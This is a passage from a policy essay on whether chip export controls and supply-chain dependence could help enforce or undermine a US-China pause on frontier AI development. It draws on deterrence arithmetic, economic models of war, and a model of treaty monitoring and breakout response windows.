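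Signalling of this kind could help with false alarms, such as an unexplained jump in power use at a Chinese site. Washington could suspend some exports until inspectors had visited, costing American companies perhaps a billion dollars a month. Beijing would learn that the concern was serious and could open the site before either side restarted training. For this to work, the loss would have to be visible and too large for a bluffer to accept. Beijing would also have to recognise the suspension as a message about the pause, and might easily mistake it for ordinary protectionism. Because signalling prevents only misunderstandings, it would not deter a government that judged its rival's resolve correctly and still expected to win the race.

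Drezner reports two older objections to the view that trade promotes peace. Realists hold that more contact gives states more to quarrel about. Other scholars accept that mutual dependence reduces conflict but find that lopsided dependence undermines this effect. The second objection is more worrying for an AI pause because the chip trade is so lopsided.

### Using China's dependence as pressure

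Lopsided trade also gives the less dependent side leverage. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib wrote *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) in response to September's calls for a slowdown. They argue that Beijing will not agree to pace AI development if the deal would leave China permanently in second place, and conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

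Pacing is less strict than a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines it as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are, without halting training. But a pause would make the same bargaining problem more severe, because it would freeze the ranking of the two countries while it lasted.

The threat of throttling makes the race less attractive to China, which matters if Beijing thinks it is about to catch up and would rather continue. But it doesn't make second place more attractive; the terms of the deal would have to do that. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler (*alesziegler's quick takes*) starts from much the same premise and expects either a continuing race or an equal ceiling on capabilities, since neither country would accept a subordinate position. Even an equal ceiling might not satisfy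 Beijing, because the United States would still have far more compute and could move ahead faster when the pause ended.

A partial restriction has some advantages over a complete cut-off. The state imposing it can tighten it in proportion to the offence, and loosen it with little harm done if the accusation turns out to be wrong. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes a rule roughly like this, proposed by Representative John Moolenaar. The United States would sell AI chips to China, but would stop whenever total American data-centre compute fell below ten times China's and resume if the ratio recovered.

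A published rule of this kind would let Beijing know in advance when sales would stop. But Moolenaar's rule depends on how much compute China has, so China could lose its imports by building good chips, even if it had kept every promise. To support a pause, the rule would have to depend on what inspectors found, and it would need better data. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. An error of that size could stop a year's sales to a country that was keeping to the pause.

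### Pressing states outside the agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" through which supplier states could apply this pressure more generally. It draws on the third article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that an international agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. They could resume sales if the country later complied.

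Only a few states would have to take part in an embargo. By Belfield's count, many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three companies, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks the supplier states would not want to equip a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated. The embargo could also be narrow, because the chips it would cover make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

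Belfield's proposal would have let states that followed the rules go on training frontier models, so it was not a pause, and he thought China would probably stay out of the agency. But supplier states could use the same mechanism to protect a US-Chinese pause from third countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money and energy but no advanced chip factories, so they would have few ways to retaliate. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would stop everyone else. Its governing council could admit other states with particular leverage over AI development.

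Belfield also argues that nobody can escape a chip embargo by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within years or even months. That is true in a race, where a developer needs the newest chips to keep up. In a pause, the frontier doesn't move, so chips that could advance it at the start can still do so until they wear out. A cut-off would therefore deter a breakout during a pause less than it would slow a competitor in a race. Scher and Thiergart likewise think it would be difficult to design shared export controls that still work against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

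Belfield lists a hardware feature that could let suppliers disable chips they had already delivered. The chips would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed cryptographic approval. Engineers would need years to develop this without making the chips too expensive or insecure. Buyers would also have to accept hardware that foreigners could switch off, and Beijing might refuse.

### When a threat deters

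A threat has to be believable, but the target must also believe that compliance will spare it. Suppose a state would gain *G* from breaking a pause, and that a cut-off would cost it *H*. It thinks the probability of a cut-off is *p* if it breaks the pause and *q* if it complies. On average it would get *G* − *pH* by breaking the pause and −*qH* by staying, so it prefers to stay when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *G*.

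If *H* is $100 billion, *p* is 80% and *q* is 10%, the threat deters any breakout worth less than $70 billion. If *q* rises to 60%, it deters only breakouts worth less than $20 billion, even though the threat is just as believable. A government that restricts trade at every opportunity may look tough without deterring anything, because it raises both probabilities.

**Belief.** Washington's recent record suggests that *p* is fairly low. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20%. In December the administration approved sales of the more capable H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump seemed to have received nothing from China in exchange, although he had won a trade truce in October without offering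 any chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributed the change to fear of trade disruption. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the restrictions are negotiable.

The US administration sometimes acts, as with November's rule on overseas data centres. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, 2 December 2026) still forecasts a muddled policy, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. A breach of a signed treaty might strengthen American resolve, since it would be a clearer provocation than ordinary rivalry, but this is untested.

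China would probably lose more than the United States if both sides limited the dispute to AI chips. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, said in Covington's *China stands to close gap in tech race with relaxed US controls* (2026) that Chinese companies were a couple of generations behind, that restrictions on chipmaking tools were holding them back, and that American firms could find plenty of buyers elsewhere. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the US Senate that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor in China's attempt to catch up that the United States could control. Both have an interest in saying so, since Estevez helped to build the controls and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

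Beijing has no reason to limit its response to chips, though. It could withhold minerals, which would spread the losses far beyond the American chip industry. McFaul also warns that disentangling the semiconductor industry alone would hurt American companies and firms in friendly countries, especially Taiwan. The governments of those countries would have to decide whether to join the cut-off.

China is also trying to reduce its exposure. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. A threat to stop selling H200 chips is unlikely to frighten a government that already discourages companies from buying them. China would find it harder to give up lithography parts and access to foreign factories, so a threat to withhold those should have more force.

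**Assurance.** The weakest part of the one-sided case is probably the promise not to cut China off if it complies. The United States has restricted advanced chips since 2022 and has never offered to restore access in exchange for China joining an AI pause. China therefore already bears much of the penalty it would face for breaking a pause agreement. If it expects the restrictions to continue whatever it does, *q* is high and a new threat gives it little extra reason to comply.

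Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate over slowing down as attempts to contain China. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, so it is better evidence of the official line than of private opinion. But the suspicion also comes up in private. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls that when he told a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

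Some American proposals would do little to remove this suspicion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Keeping the controls would protect the American lead, but China would get no relief from them by cooperating. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge Beijing's capabilities. If he is right, the United States can safely offer China more than Amodei suggests.

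Washington could turn its existing restrictions into an incentive by lifting them gradually as inspectors confirmed that China was complying. Belfield's plan includes such a path, and he uses it to answer the complaint that the plan would antagonise China. But if China later broke out of the pause, chips received as a reward could help it move faster. In the formal model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind the leader catches up in 12 months with its own compute and in 4.4 months with the leader's. Tariff cuts would be a safer reward, since they add no training capacity. Rented computing power would be another option, because the supplier could withdraw it within a day.

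Throttling also restrains only one party. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If the United States broke out of the pause, China could cut off mineral supplies, but American stockpiles might last longer than the time China has to respond. A threat that keeps the follower in a pause may do little to restrain the leader, and the follower has less reason to sign if it knows this.

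### How long chips will remain a chokepoint

A threat to withhold chips is useful only while China needs foreign ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly move chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers are finding ways to do more with less hardware, as DeepSeek did. The AI race also increasingly depends on how quickly a country puts AI to use across its economy, and smaller models are often enough for that. Chatham House accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute but expects developers to get around any single point of control.

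The point about widespread use matters least here, since a pause restricts the development of new models and lets people use existing ones. Serving those models to millions of people also takes many chips, so a cut-off could still hurt. Efficiency gains are a more serious problem, because a country violating a pause only needs enough chips to resume development, and better methods keep lowering that number. In a race, a country with fewer chips would still be at a disadvantage, because its rival could use the same methods on more hardware.

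Rhodium Group's estimates are the best reply. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies in two scenarios. In the first, Washington takes a transactional approach, and Chinese companies rent American compute through large US cloud providers. In the second, enforcement is strict, with no H200 sales and much less smuggling and remote access. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in each scenario.

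| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If total American compute is the same in both scenarios, moving from the transactional approach to strict enforcement would reduce China's compute by about 40% in 2027. In 2030, the reduction would be about 70% if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly and 40% if it grew quickly. By these estimates, the United States could still do real damage in 2030 even if China's chip industry grew quickly. To support a threat, a chokepoint only has to last through the years when the threat is needed.

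In its reply, Rhodium Group concedes part of Chatham House's case. It says the United States must put an end to smuggling and unregulated remote access for either policy to be coherent. That would take more determination than the country has shown so far. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the officials in charge. The department placed restrictions on Megaspeed in November 2026, after the affair became public.

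Chatham House recommends adding other controls, such as compute thresholds, limits on how people can query advanced models, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all of these would be harder than evading one. But several work only on companies that use foreign services, which a government breaking the pause in its own data centres would not need.

The threat could therefore support a pause that began in the next few years better than one that began in 2035, as in Plan A, because China may make enough good chips for itself by then. But an early pause faces a political obstacle. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged in September that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, though he saw an opening for narrower cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks.

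## The case that dependence gives states a reason to break out first

A state that fears losing its foreign supplies if it cheats might also lose them even if it complies. If it expects to lose them anyway, it may prefer to restart AI development while it still has the chips and machines it needs. Political scientists and economists have used similar reasoning to explain why countries that relied on imports have sometimes attacked their suppliers. They were writing about war, which is much more damaging than breaking a pause and much harder to hide.

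### Promises that a supplier cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may still fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit an advantage it will have later. Robert Powell later showed that this problem can lead to war under four conditions, which Bonfatti and O'Rourke list in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (2018). The conditions are that states cannot commit to a future division of what they are disputing, either can go to war to secure an expected share of it permanently, war destroys part of it, and the balance of power changes over time.

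Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 billion a year for three years. State A would have a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance from next year, and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 60% of the $270 billion that would be left, or $162 billion, to A. If A keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole $100 billion this year. After that, A can demand only what a war would then be worth to it, 20% of the $180 billion that would be left, or $36 billion. Peace is therefore worth at most $136 billion to A, so it fights, even though the war destroys $30 billion that the two could have shared.

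Dependence on imports can make even a growing state expect to weaken, though the usual example is an established power watching a rival catch up. The United States could promise China ten years of chip supplies in return for a pause, and the president who signed might intend to keep the promise. But a later president or Congress could stop the supplies, and by then China might have built many data centres that needed American parts. China would also struggle to promise credibly that it would not exploit whatever chip industry it built during the pause.

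*International Power*, a 2025 economics paper, also traces coercive power to unequal dependence. A country that needs a trading relationship less than its partner does can demand better terms once the partner relies on the trade. The paper's measure of this power gives more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily replace, so lithography machines should count for far more than their price alone would indicate.

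### What states expect of future trade

Liberals have long argued that trade makes war too expensive, and realists that dependence makes states insecure. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that either can happen, depending on "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment" (quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF).

*On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) sets out the theory using two trading states, one of which would lose more than the other if the trade ended. The more dependent state cares mainly about its security, which it thinks depends on reliable access to materials and markets. It compares what it expects from future trade with what it expects from conflict. It has good reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue, but if it expects to lose the trade, a high volume today only means it has more to lose.

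For example, trade might be worth $100 billion a year to a country while it lasts, and a cut-off might cost it $60 billion a year. If the country thinks there is a 90% chance that trade will stay open next year, the relationship is worth $84 billion on average. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the relationship is worth minus $12 billion, even though the amount of trade today is the same.

Copeland lists six things that can make a supplier less reliable. The supplier may fear its customer's economic growth or dislike the customer's relations with other great powers. It may also run short of raw materials, react to a third power's aggression, intervene in an unstable small state that both countries need, or have a legislature that rejects the government's trade policy. The last four don't depend on the customer's behavior. China could keep every promise in a pause agreement and still lose its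 chip supply because of a crisis over Taiwan or a vote in Congress.

Morelli and Sonno object that Copeland studied major conflicts and left out similar situations that stayed peaceful, so he would have missed many cases in which trade prevented a war. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) also criticize studies such as Copeland's for not explaining how the international system shapes a state's expectations. Without such an explanation, it is easy to decide after a war that the attacker must have been pessimistic. Formal models help because they derive expectations from factors such as growth rates and military strength.

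### A growing importer that its rival can blockade

Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model has an industrial leader, a follower that is catching up, and a resource-rich country that sells raw materials but makes no strategic decisions. In each period, the leader and the follower choose how large an army to build. The leader then either starts a war or offers the follower a share of what is in dispute, and the follower accepts or fights. The winner of a war permanently gets everything in dispute. Production and trade take place at the end of the period.

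If the leader cannot blockade the follower, only the leader has a reason to start a war, because the follower's industry is growing faster and the follower gets stronger by waiting. When war has almost no net cost, the leader attacks if the follower's present share of their combined industry is less than the square of its future share, slightly discounted. With a 10% discount, the leader would attack a follower whose industry was about to grow from a quarter of the size of the leader's to the same size, but not one whose industry started at half the size.

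A blockade can reverse this. The follower then has to equip its army from its own raw materials, which are growing more slowly than its industry. Its power is proportional to the square root of the product of its industry and its raw materials, both measured relative to the leader's economy. If its industry grows by 20% and its raw materials shrink by 30% relative to that economy, its power falls by about 8%. The follower can therefore grow weaker as it gets richer, and it attacks first if it expects to weaken enough. Even if its military power holds steady, it may attack because a blockade would soon hurt its consumers much more than it would today.

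A follower attacks for these reasons only if its dependence on imports is rising and the leader can interrupt those imports. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Japan in 1941 fits their model best, though they do not claim the model explains the war by itself.

In an extension of the model, the follower can seize the resource-rich country and become self-sufficient, which removes its reason to attack the leader. But if the follower is catching up quickly, this gives the leader a reason to attack, because a blockade would no longer hold the follower back. The leader could instead give up its ability to blockade to reassure the follower. That makes sense only if the follower is catching up slowly, since otherwise the leader would soon want to fight and use the blockade.

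China could become self-sufficient in chips by building factories rather than by conquest. If the same reasoning applies, success would make China less afraid of its suppliers and the United States more afraid of China. The United States, as the leader, might then be the state most tempted to break out early.

The model fits the chip trade poorly in one respect, because its leader blockades the follower only in wartime and a peaceful follower can buy everything it wants. American chip controls already apply in peacetime, so China has less left to protect by acting early than the model's follower does. The controls also make the threat of further restrictions more credible.

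### A weak state whose growth depends on a strong one

Monteiro and Debs explain why a weak state might start a war that it will probably lose. Their model has a challenger, which needs resources from abroad, and a hegemon, which can influence the terms on which the challenger gets them. In each period the challenger makes an investment that produces wealth. The hegemon proposes how to divide this wealth or declares war, and the challenger accepts or fights. If they agree, the hegemon can still take more, up to a limit, before both receive their payoffs.

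The central assumption is that the hegemon cannot credibly promise to leave the challenger's returns alone. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and the usual result is that people invest too little. A challenger that kept all its returns would invest until another dollar brought in only a dollar. But if it has a one-in-four chance of winning a war, it can bargain for only about a quarter of what it produces, so it stops investing when another dollar would still bring in about four dollars.

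The losses can be large. Suppose an investment produces wealth equal to twice its square root, in units chosen so that net wealth is highest when 1 is invested. A challenger with a one-in-four chance of winning a war invests a sixteenth of that amount, and the two countries together lose 56% of the maximum net wealth. With an even chance of winning, the challenger invests a quarter, and they lose 25%. War breaks out if the wealth lost under peace is greater than the cost of fighting.

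Weakness makes war more likely in this model. A weak challenger does badly in both war and peace, because in peace it cannot threaten the hegemon effectively. Even a challenger whose power is rising may fight now rather than wait, because the hegemon is restricting its growth in the meantime. The hegemon would gain in some ways from the challenger's growth, but it worries that the challenger will turn its wealth into military power. If both expect a war, the hegemon takes as much as it can, the challenger invests less, and peace becomes less worth keeping.

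During a pause, Chinese companies would still want foreign chips to run existing models. If Washington could raise the price or stop the supply at any time, they would invest less in products that needed those chips, and China would lose that investment every year the pause lasted. But a breakout would solve the problem only if it produced AI powerful enough to end China's dependence on foreign chips. A slightly better model would leave China just as dependent and give Washington a reason to cut off the supply.

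Monteiro and Debs expect the problem to be milder where trade institutions make it hard for the hegemon to single out one country, or where the challenger has a large sphere of influence. Such institutions do little to protect trade in advanced chips, because governments can usually justify controls on national security grounds.

### Dependence that is about to increase

*Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) models two states that both gain from trade. In each period, either state can end the trade. State 1 then proposes a settlement of a political dispute, and State 2 accepts it or goes to war. A state that loses the trade pays a one-off adjustment cost to find other partners. In each period, the states become more dependent with probability *d*, which permanently raises this cost from *a* to *a*′.

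As long as dependence stays the same, there is no war. The more dependent State 2 is, the more it concedes, because a war would cost it its trade as well. An expected increase has the opposite effect at first. State 2 knows that it will soon have to concede more, so it demands compensation now. If the increase is large or likely to come soon, State 1 cannot offer enough even by giving up the whole dispute. Provided both states keep trading, war follows when

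*δd*(*a*′ − *a*) > *p* + *c* + (1 − *β*)*γ* + (1 − *δ*)*a*.

The left side is the increase State 2 expects in its adjustment cost next period, discounted by *δ*. The right side combines State 2's reasons to avoid a war: State 1 would win with probability *p*, fighting would cost State 2 *c*, and State 2 would lose a share 1 − *β* of the trade benefit *γ*.

A much smaller increase in State 2's adjustment cost leads it to fight if it expects the increase soon. Suppose the disputed issue is worth 1 in each period, State 1 has an even chance of winning, *c* is 0.1, trade is worth 0.2 and half of its value would survive a war, *δ* is 0.99, and State 2's present adjustment cost is 0.5. If State 2 expects the increase within about two periods, it fights when the new cost would exceed 1.9, but if it expects the increase in about ten periods, it fights only when the new cost would exceed 7.6.

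Benson and colleagues think such wars are rare because governments can foresee the danger. If a war would destroy much of the value of the trade, State 1 prefers to end the trade and settle the dispute peacefully. Both states are also better off if they limit how far or how quickly dependence grows. Copeland, by contrast, thinks decisions to cut trade contribute to the pessimism that leads to war. Both views could be right, because limiting trade before a country becomes dependent is very different from cutting off a country that already is. Chinese companies already relied on foreign chips when the broad American controls began.

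In this model, fear that an outside event will end the trade can also cause a war, but only if the war itself would destroy little of the trade. Similarly, if the United States expected China to blockade Taiwan within two years, it might have a reason to restart AI development while Taiwanese chips were still arriving.

### Breaking a pause instead of starting a war

The closest thing to a first strike in a pause would be secretly resuming training. A state could also stockpile chips or race to replace foreign suppliers. Neither is a breakout unless the treaty forbids it, but both would make a later breakout easier.

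A state would lose much less from any of these than from a war. A secret training project might cost billions of dollars, but it would not destroy cities or kill soldiers. In all three models, conflict is more likely when states lose less by fighting. A problem too small to justify a war could therefore justify breaking a pause.

A country that secretly trains a model can also keep buying chips and parts until somebody notices, whereas one that starts a war can expect to lose most of its trade with the enemy at once. In Benson and colleagues' terms, *β* is close to 1 until the training is discovered. State 1 would also have less reason to end the trade in advance, so the precaution that they expect to prevent most wars would be less likely to work.

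On the other hand, the winner of a war in these models keeps the prize permanently, while a breakout may bring no lasting gain. If inspectors discovered a Chinese project after a few months, the United States could restart its own programme with several times as much compute, leaving China worse off than if it had stayed in the pause. A breakout resembles the wars in the models only if the state expects to gain an irreversible lead before its rivals can respond. Leaders who believe in a sudden jump to superintelligence are more likely to expect that than leaders who think AI will improve gradually.

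Stockpiling and reshoring could also weaken a pause even if neither state breaks out. A government that fears being cut off may buy two years' worth of parts for defensive reasons, and its rival may think it is preparing to cheat. *Economic Decoupling as a Readiness Signaling Device* (2026) is more reassuring. It models decoupling between two economically integrated superpowers as a way to deter aggression, and a state that needs its rival less could respond more firmly to a treaty violation. But the rival would have to judge whether the state was preparing to enforce the pause or leave it, and the factories would look the same in both cases.

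### Time to build chips during a pause

A pause would hold AI models roughly where they are, but chip industries could keep improving unless the treaty restricted them too. China could spend those years developing its own lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. It would probably do so without a pause as well, but American companies would then be using their better chips to build better models in the meantime. During a pause, China could catch up in hardware without falling further behind in AI.

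The threat of a cut-off would then deter less each year. In the previous section's first example, the threat of a $100 billion cut-off deterred any breakout worth less than $70 billion. Suppose the probabilities stay the same but new domestic factories reduce the cost of a cut-off by $15 billion a year. A state that would gain $50 billion from breaking out would remain in the pause at first, but it would have a reason to leave before the end of the second year, even if the supplier had kept all its promises.

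As the supplier, Washington can foresee this, so it might refuse to sign a long pause, or sign one and leave while it still had the advantage. In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, the same reasoning leads the leader to attack a fast-growing follower. The United States could use the pause too, by opening mineral refineries and moving more chip production out of Taiwan. By the end, each side might have little left to threaten the other with.

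How serious this is depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft would limit chip research and unmonitored factories, which would considerably slow China's shift to domestic chip production. That would keep China dependent on suppliers it does not trust, so Beijing would probably want something substantial in return.

### Economic weapons in more hands

When Farrell and Newman wrote about weaponised interdependence in 2019, their main examples were of American power over other countries. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they argue that other states now have economic weapons too, and compare the spread of these weapons to that of nuclear weapons. They date the change to June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China. They write that the United States is discovering what it is like to be treated as it has treated others.

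If the nuclear comparison holds, the spread of supply chain weapons might make a pause safer. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, and China could still withhold minerals after losing access to American chips. Neither side could then expect to cut off the other without facing retaliation.

Unlike a missile, a chokepoint loses power when the other side finds another supplier, and customers start looking for one as soon as they expect trouble. China's control of gallium will matter much less once other countries have built enough refineries, and so will ASML's machines if Chinese engineers can copy them. The owner of a weakening chokepoint therefore has a reason to use it soon, and its customers have a reason to prepare. That pressure would be strongest just before a new source of supply opened. This makes economic weapons less suited to a long, stable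 stand-off than nuclear ones.

### Acting now or waiting

The main objection to this argument is that breaking out would cause the loss that the dependent state fears. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) accepts that one-sided dependence gives the stronger side leverage, but concludes that trade usually calms disputes before they turn violent. Morelli and Sonno's own statistical analysis found fewer military disputes between pairs of countries that depended more on each other. For a state that needs foreign supplies and expects to keep them, staying in the pause is usually the sensible choice.

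A state that is unsure of its supplies must compare its chances now with its chances later. Suppose it thinks a breakout today would have a 20% chance of gaining a lasting lead. If it waits a year and foreign supplies continue, its own factories will raise that chance to 30%, but if supplies are cut off in the meantime, the chance will fall to 5%. It should wait if it thinks a cut-off is less than 40% likely. If its factories would raise the chance to just 22%, it should wait only if it thinks a cut-off is less than about 12% likely.

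A state's reason to break out first therefore depends mostly on how quickly it is becoming self-sufficient and how likely it thinks it is to lose its supplies without having cheated. In the models by Bonfatti and O'Rourke and by Benson and colleagues, a state has the strongest reason to act early when its dependence is rising. China seems to be making progress with its own chips, so its dependence is probably falling, which is a reason to wait. Its distrust of American promises is a reason to act sooner, but if it broke out early, it would also face a rival with far more compute.

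However, a state that stays in the pause for these reasons may only be waiting for a better time to leave. Its compliance in the first few years would be weak evidence of what it would do once its factories were ready.

An announced cut-off could quickly make an early breakout more attractive, even if the supplier only meant to give fair warning. If the Netherlands said that ASML would stop servicing its machines in China in twelve months, Chinese factories would keep running, but Beijing would know that its position was about to get worse. A government that had been content to wait might then decide that it had to act within the year. An immediate cut-off would do more damage but leave less time to exploit the remaining supplies.

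## How dependence changes the incentive to cheat

The models of war explain why a dependent state might act early, but they leave out inspectors, who might catch a secret return to AI development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models two countries that agree to a pause and pay for monitoring. Each then decides whether to comply or restart in secret. The model does not include trade, but supply still matters because chips determine how fast a secret project catches up, and a cut-off would change how much each outcome is worth.

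### What each outcome is worth

Each country can pause or advance, so there are four possible outcomes. Gan calculates the value of each from assumed numbers. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control over a world with advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries split that control equally if they both pause or both advance. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all this value is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

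| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C*: both countries pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| *T*: it breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| *R*: both countries race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| *S*: it waits while the rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

With these values, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains 0.7 by breaking out if the other pauses, and 0.4 by racing if the other races. Without monitoring, both race and get 1.0 each, although a joint pause would give them 2.5 each. Each country would therefore give up at most 1.5 for monitoring.

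### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret project, and *w* the response window in months. Inspectors then discover a breakout in time with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheat gets *R*. If they don't, the cheat gets *T*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as *C* is at least as large as the average of *T* and *R*, weighted by those probabilities. Rearranged, that condition is

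*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) / *w*.

The logarithm measures how tempting a breakout is, and with the values above it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is 12 months, deterrence requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to sign. Gan assumes that it costs each of them 27*m*. A country accepts this only if the cost is no more than its gain from cooperating, so

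*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/27,

which comes to 0.056 discoveries a month. Some level of monitoring can meet both conditions only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months. This is the critical response window. If a country has less time than that to respond, any monitoring strong enough to deter its rival would cost more than the pause is worth.

This kind of deterrence leaves a lot of risk. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, inspectors would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. A government would still expect to lose by cheating, because it would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, a government would need about 0.19 discoveries a month at the start of the pause. The burden of achieving that rate would be more than three times the value of cooperation. Leaders who fear they could never recover from a rival's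 successful breakout may find this kind of deterrence too weak to rely on.

An earlier model is simpler and more optimistic. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume that mutual compliance is worth 1, losing a race is worth 0, winning is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating first is then worthwhile only if it gives a country more than a 74% chance of winning, and fast detection could keep that chance close to 50%. The threshold falls to 56% if winning is worth 2, so the result depends heavily on how much leaders want to win. The model leaves out monitoring costs, and its threshold does not change over time. Gan's main addition is that the same agreement can work in its first year and fail in its second.

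### Why the window closes

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as it gets closer, and it needs 12 months to close the gap.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* judges the American lead to be about four to eight months and guesses that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to training on the outputs of American models.

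A pause freezes the gap between the two countries' models, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips to close the same gap with.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of pausing after paying for them |
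|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would prefer a race to a pause with enough monitoring. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, which ends the pause in this example. If compute doubled every three months, research capacity would double every six months instead of every year, and the pause could last only until month 10.9. A government watching only the two countries' models would see no change in either case.

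Better algorithms would also shorten the window, though the model leaves them out. Barnett's lowest estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a pause and had the same effect as extra chips, effective compute would double roughly every three and a half months, close to the faster case.

The last date on which the pause is workable depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the baseline price, a response window of 3.45 months is enough, and the pause holds until month 31.8. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a secret project could catch up. At double the baseline price, the required window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so no pause can start. A slow response also makes the last workable date earlier. If the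 compliant country needs one month to restart its programme, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9.

Gan also considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research. The requirement makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the pause lasts until month 25.5. These dates are still well short of the five-year halt in Plan A.

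### Where chip supply comes in

Compute growth is fixed in the model, but in reality it depends on a few factories. If those factories stopped making AI chips, neither country's research capacity would grow, and a project that began in the third year would take as long to catch up as one that began in the first. This is probably the clearest way a concentrated supply chain could help a pause last, since governments would have only a few plants to close.

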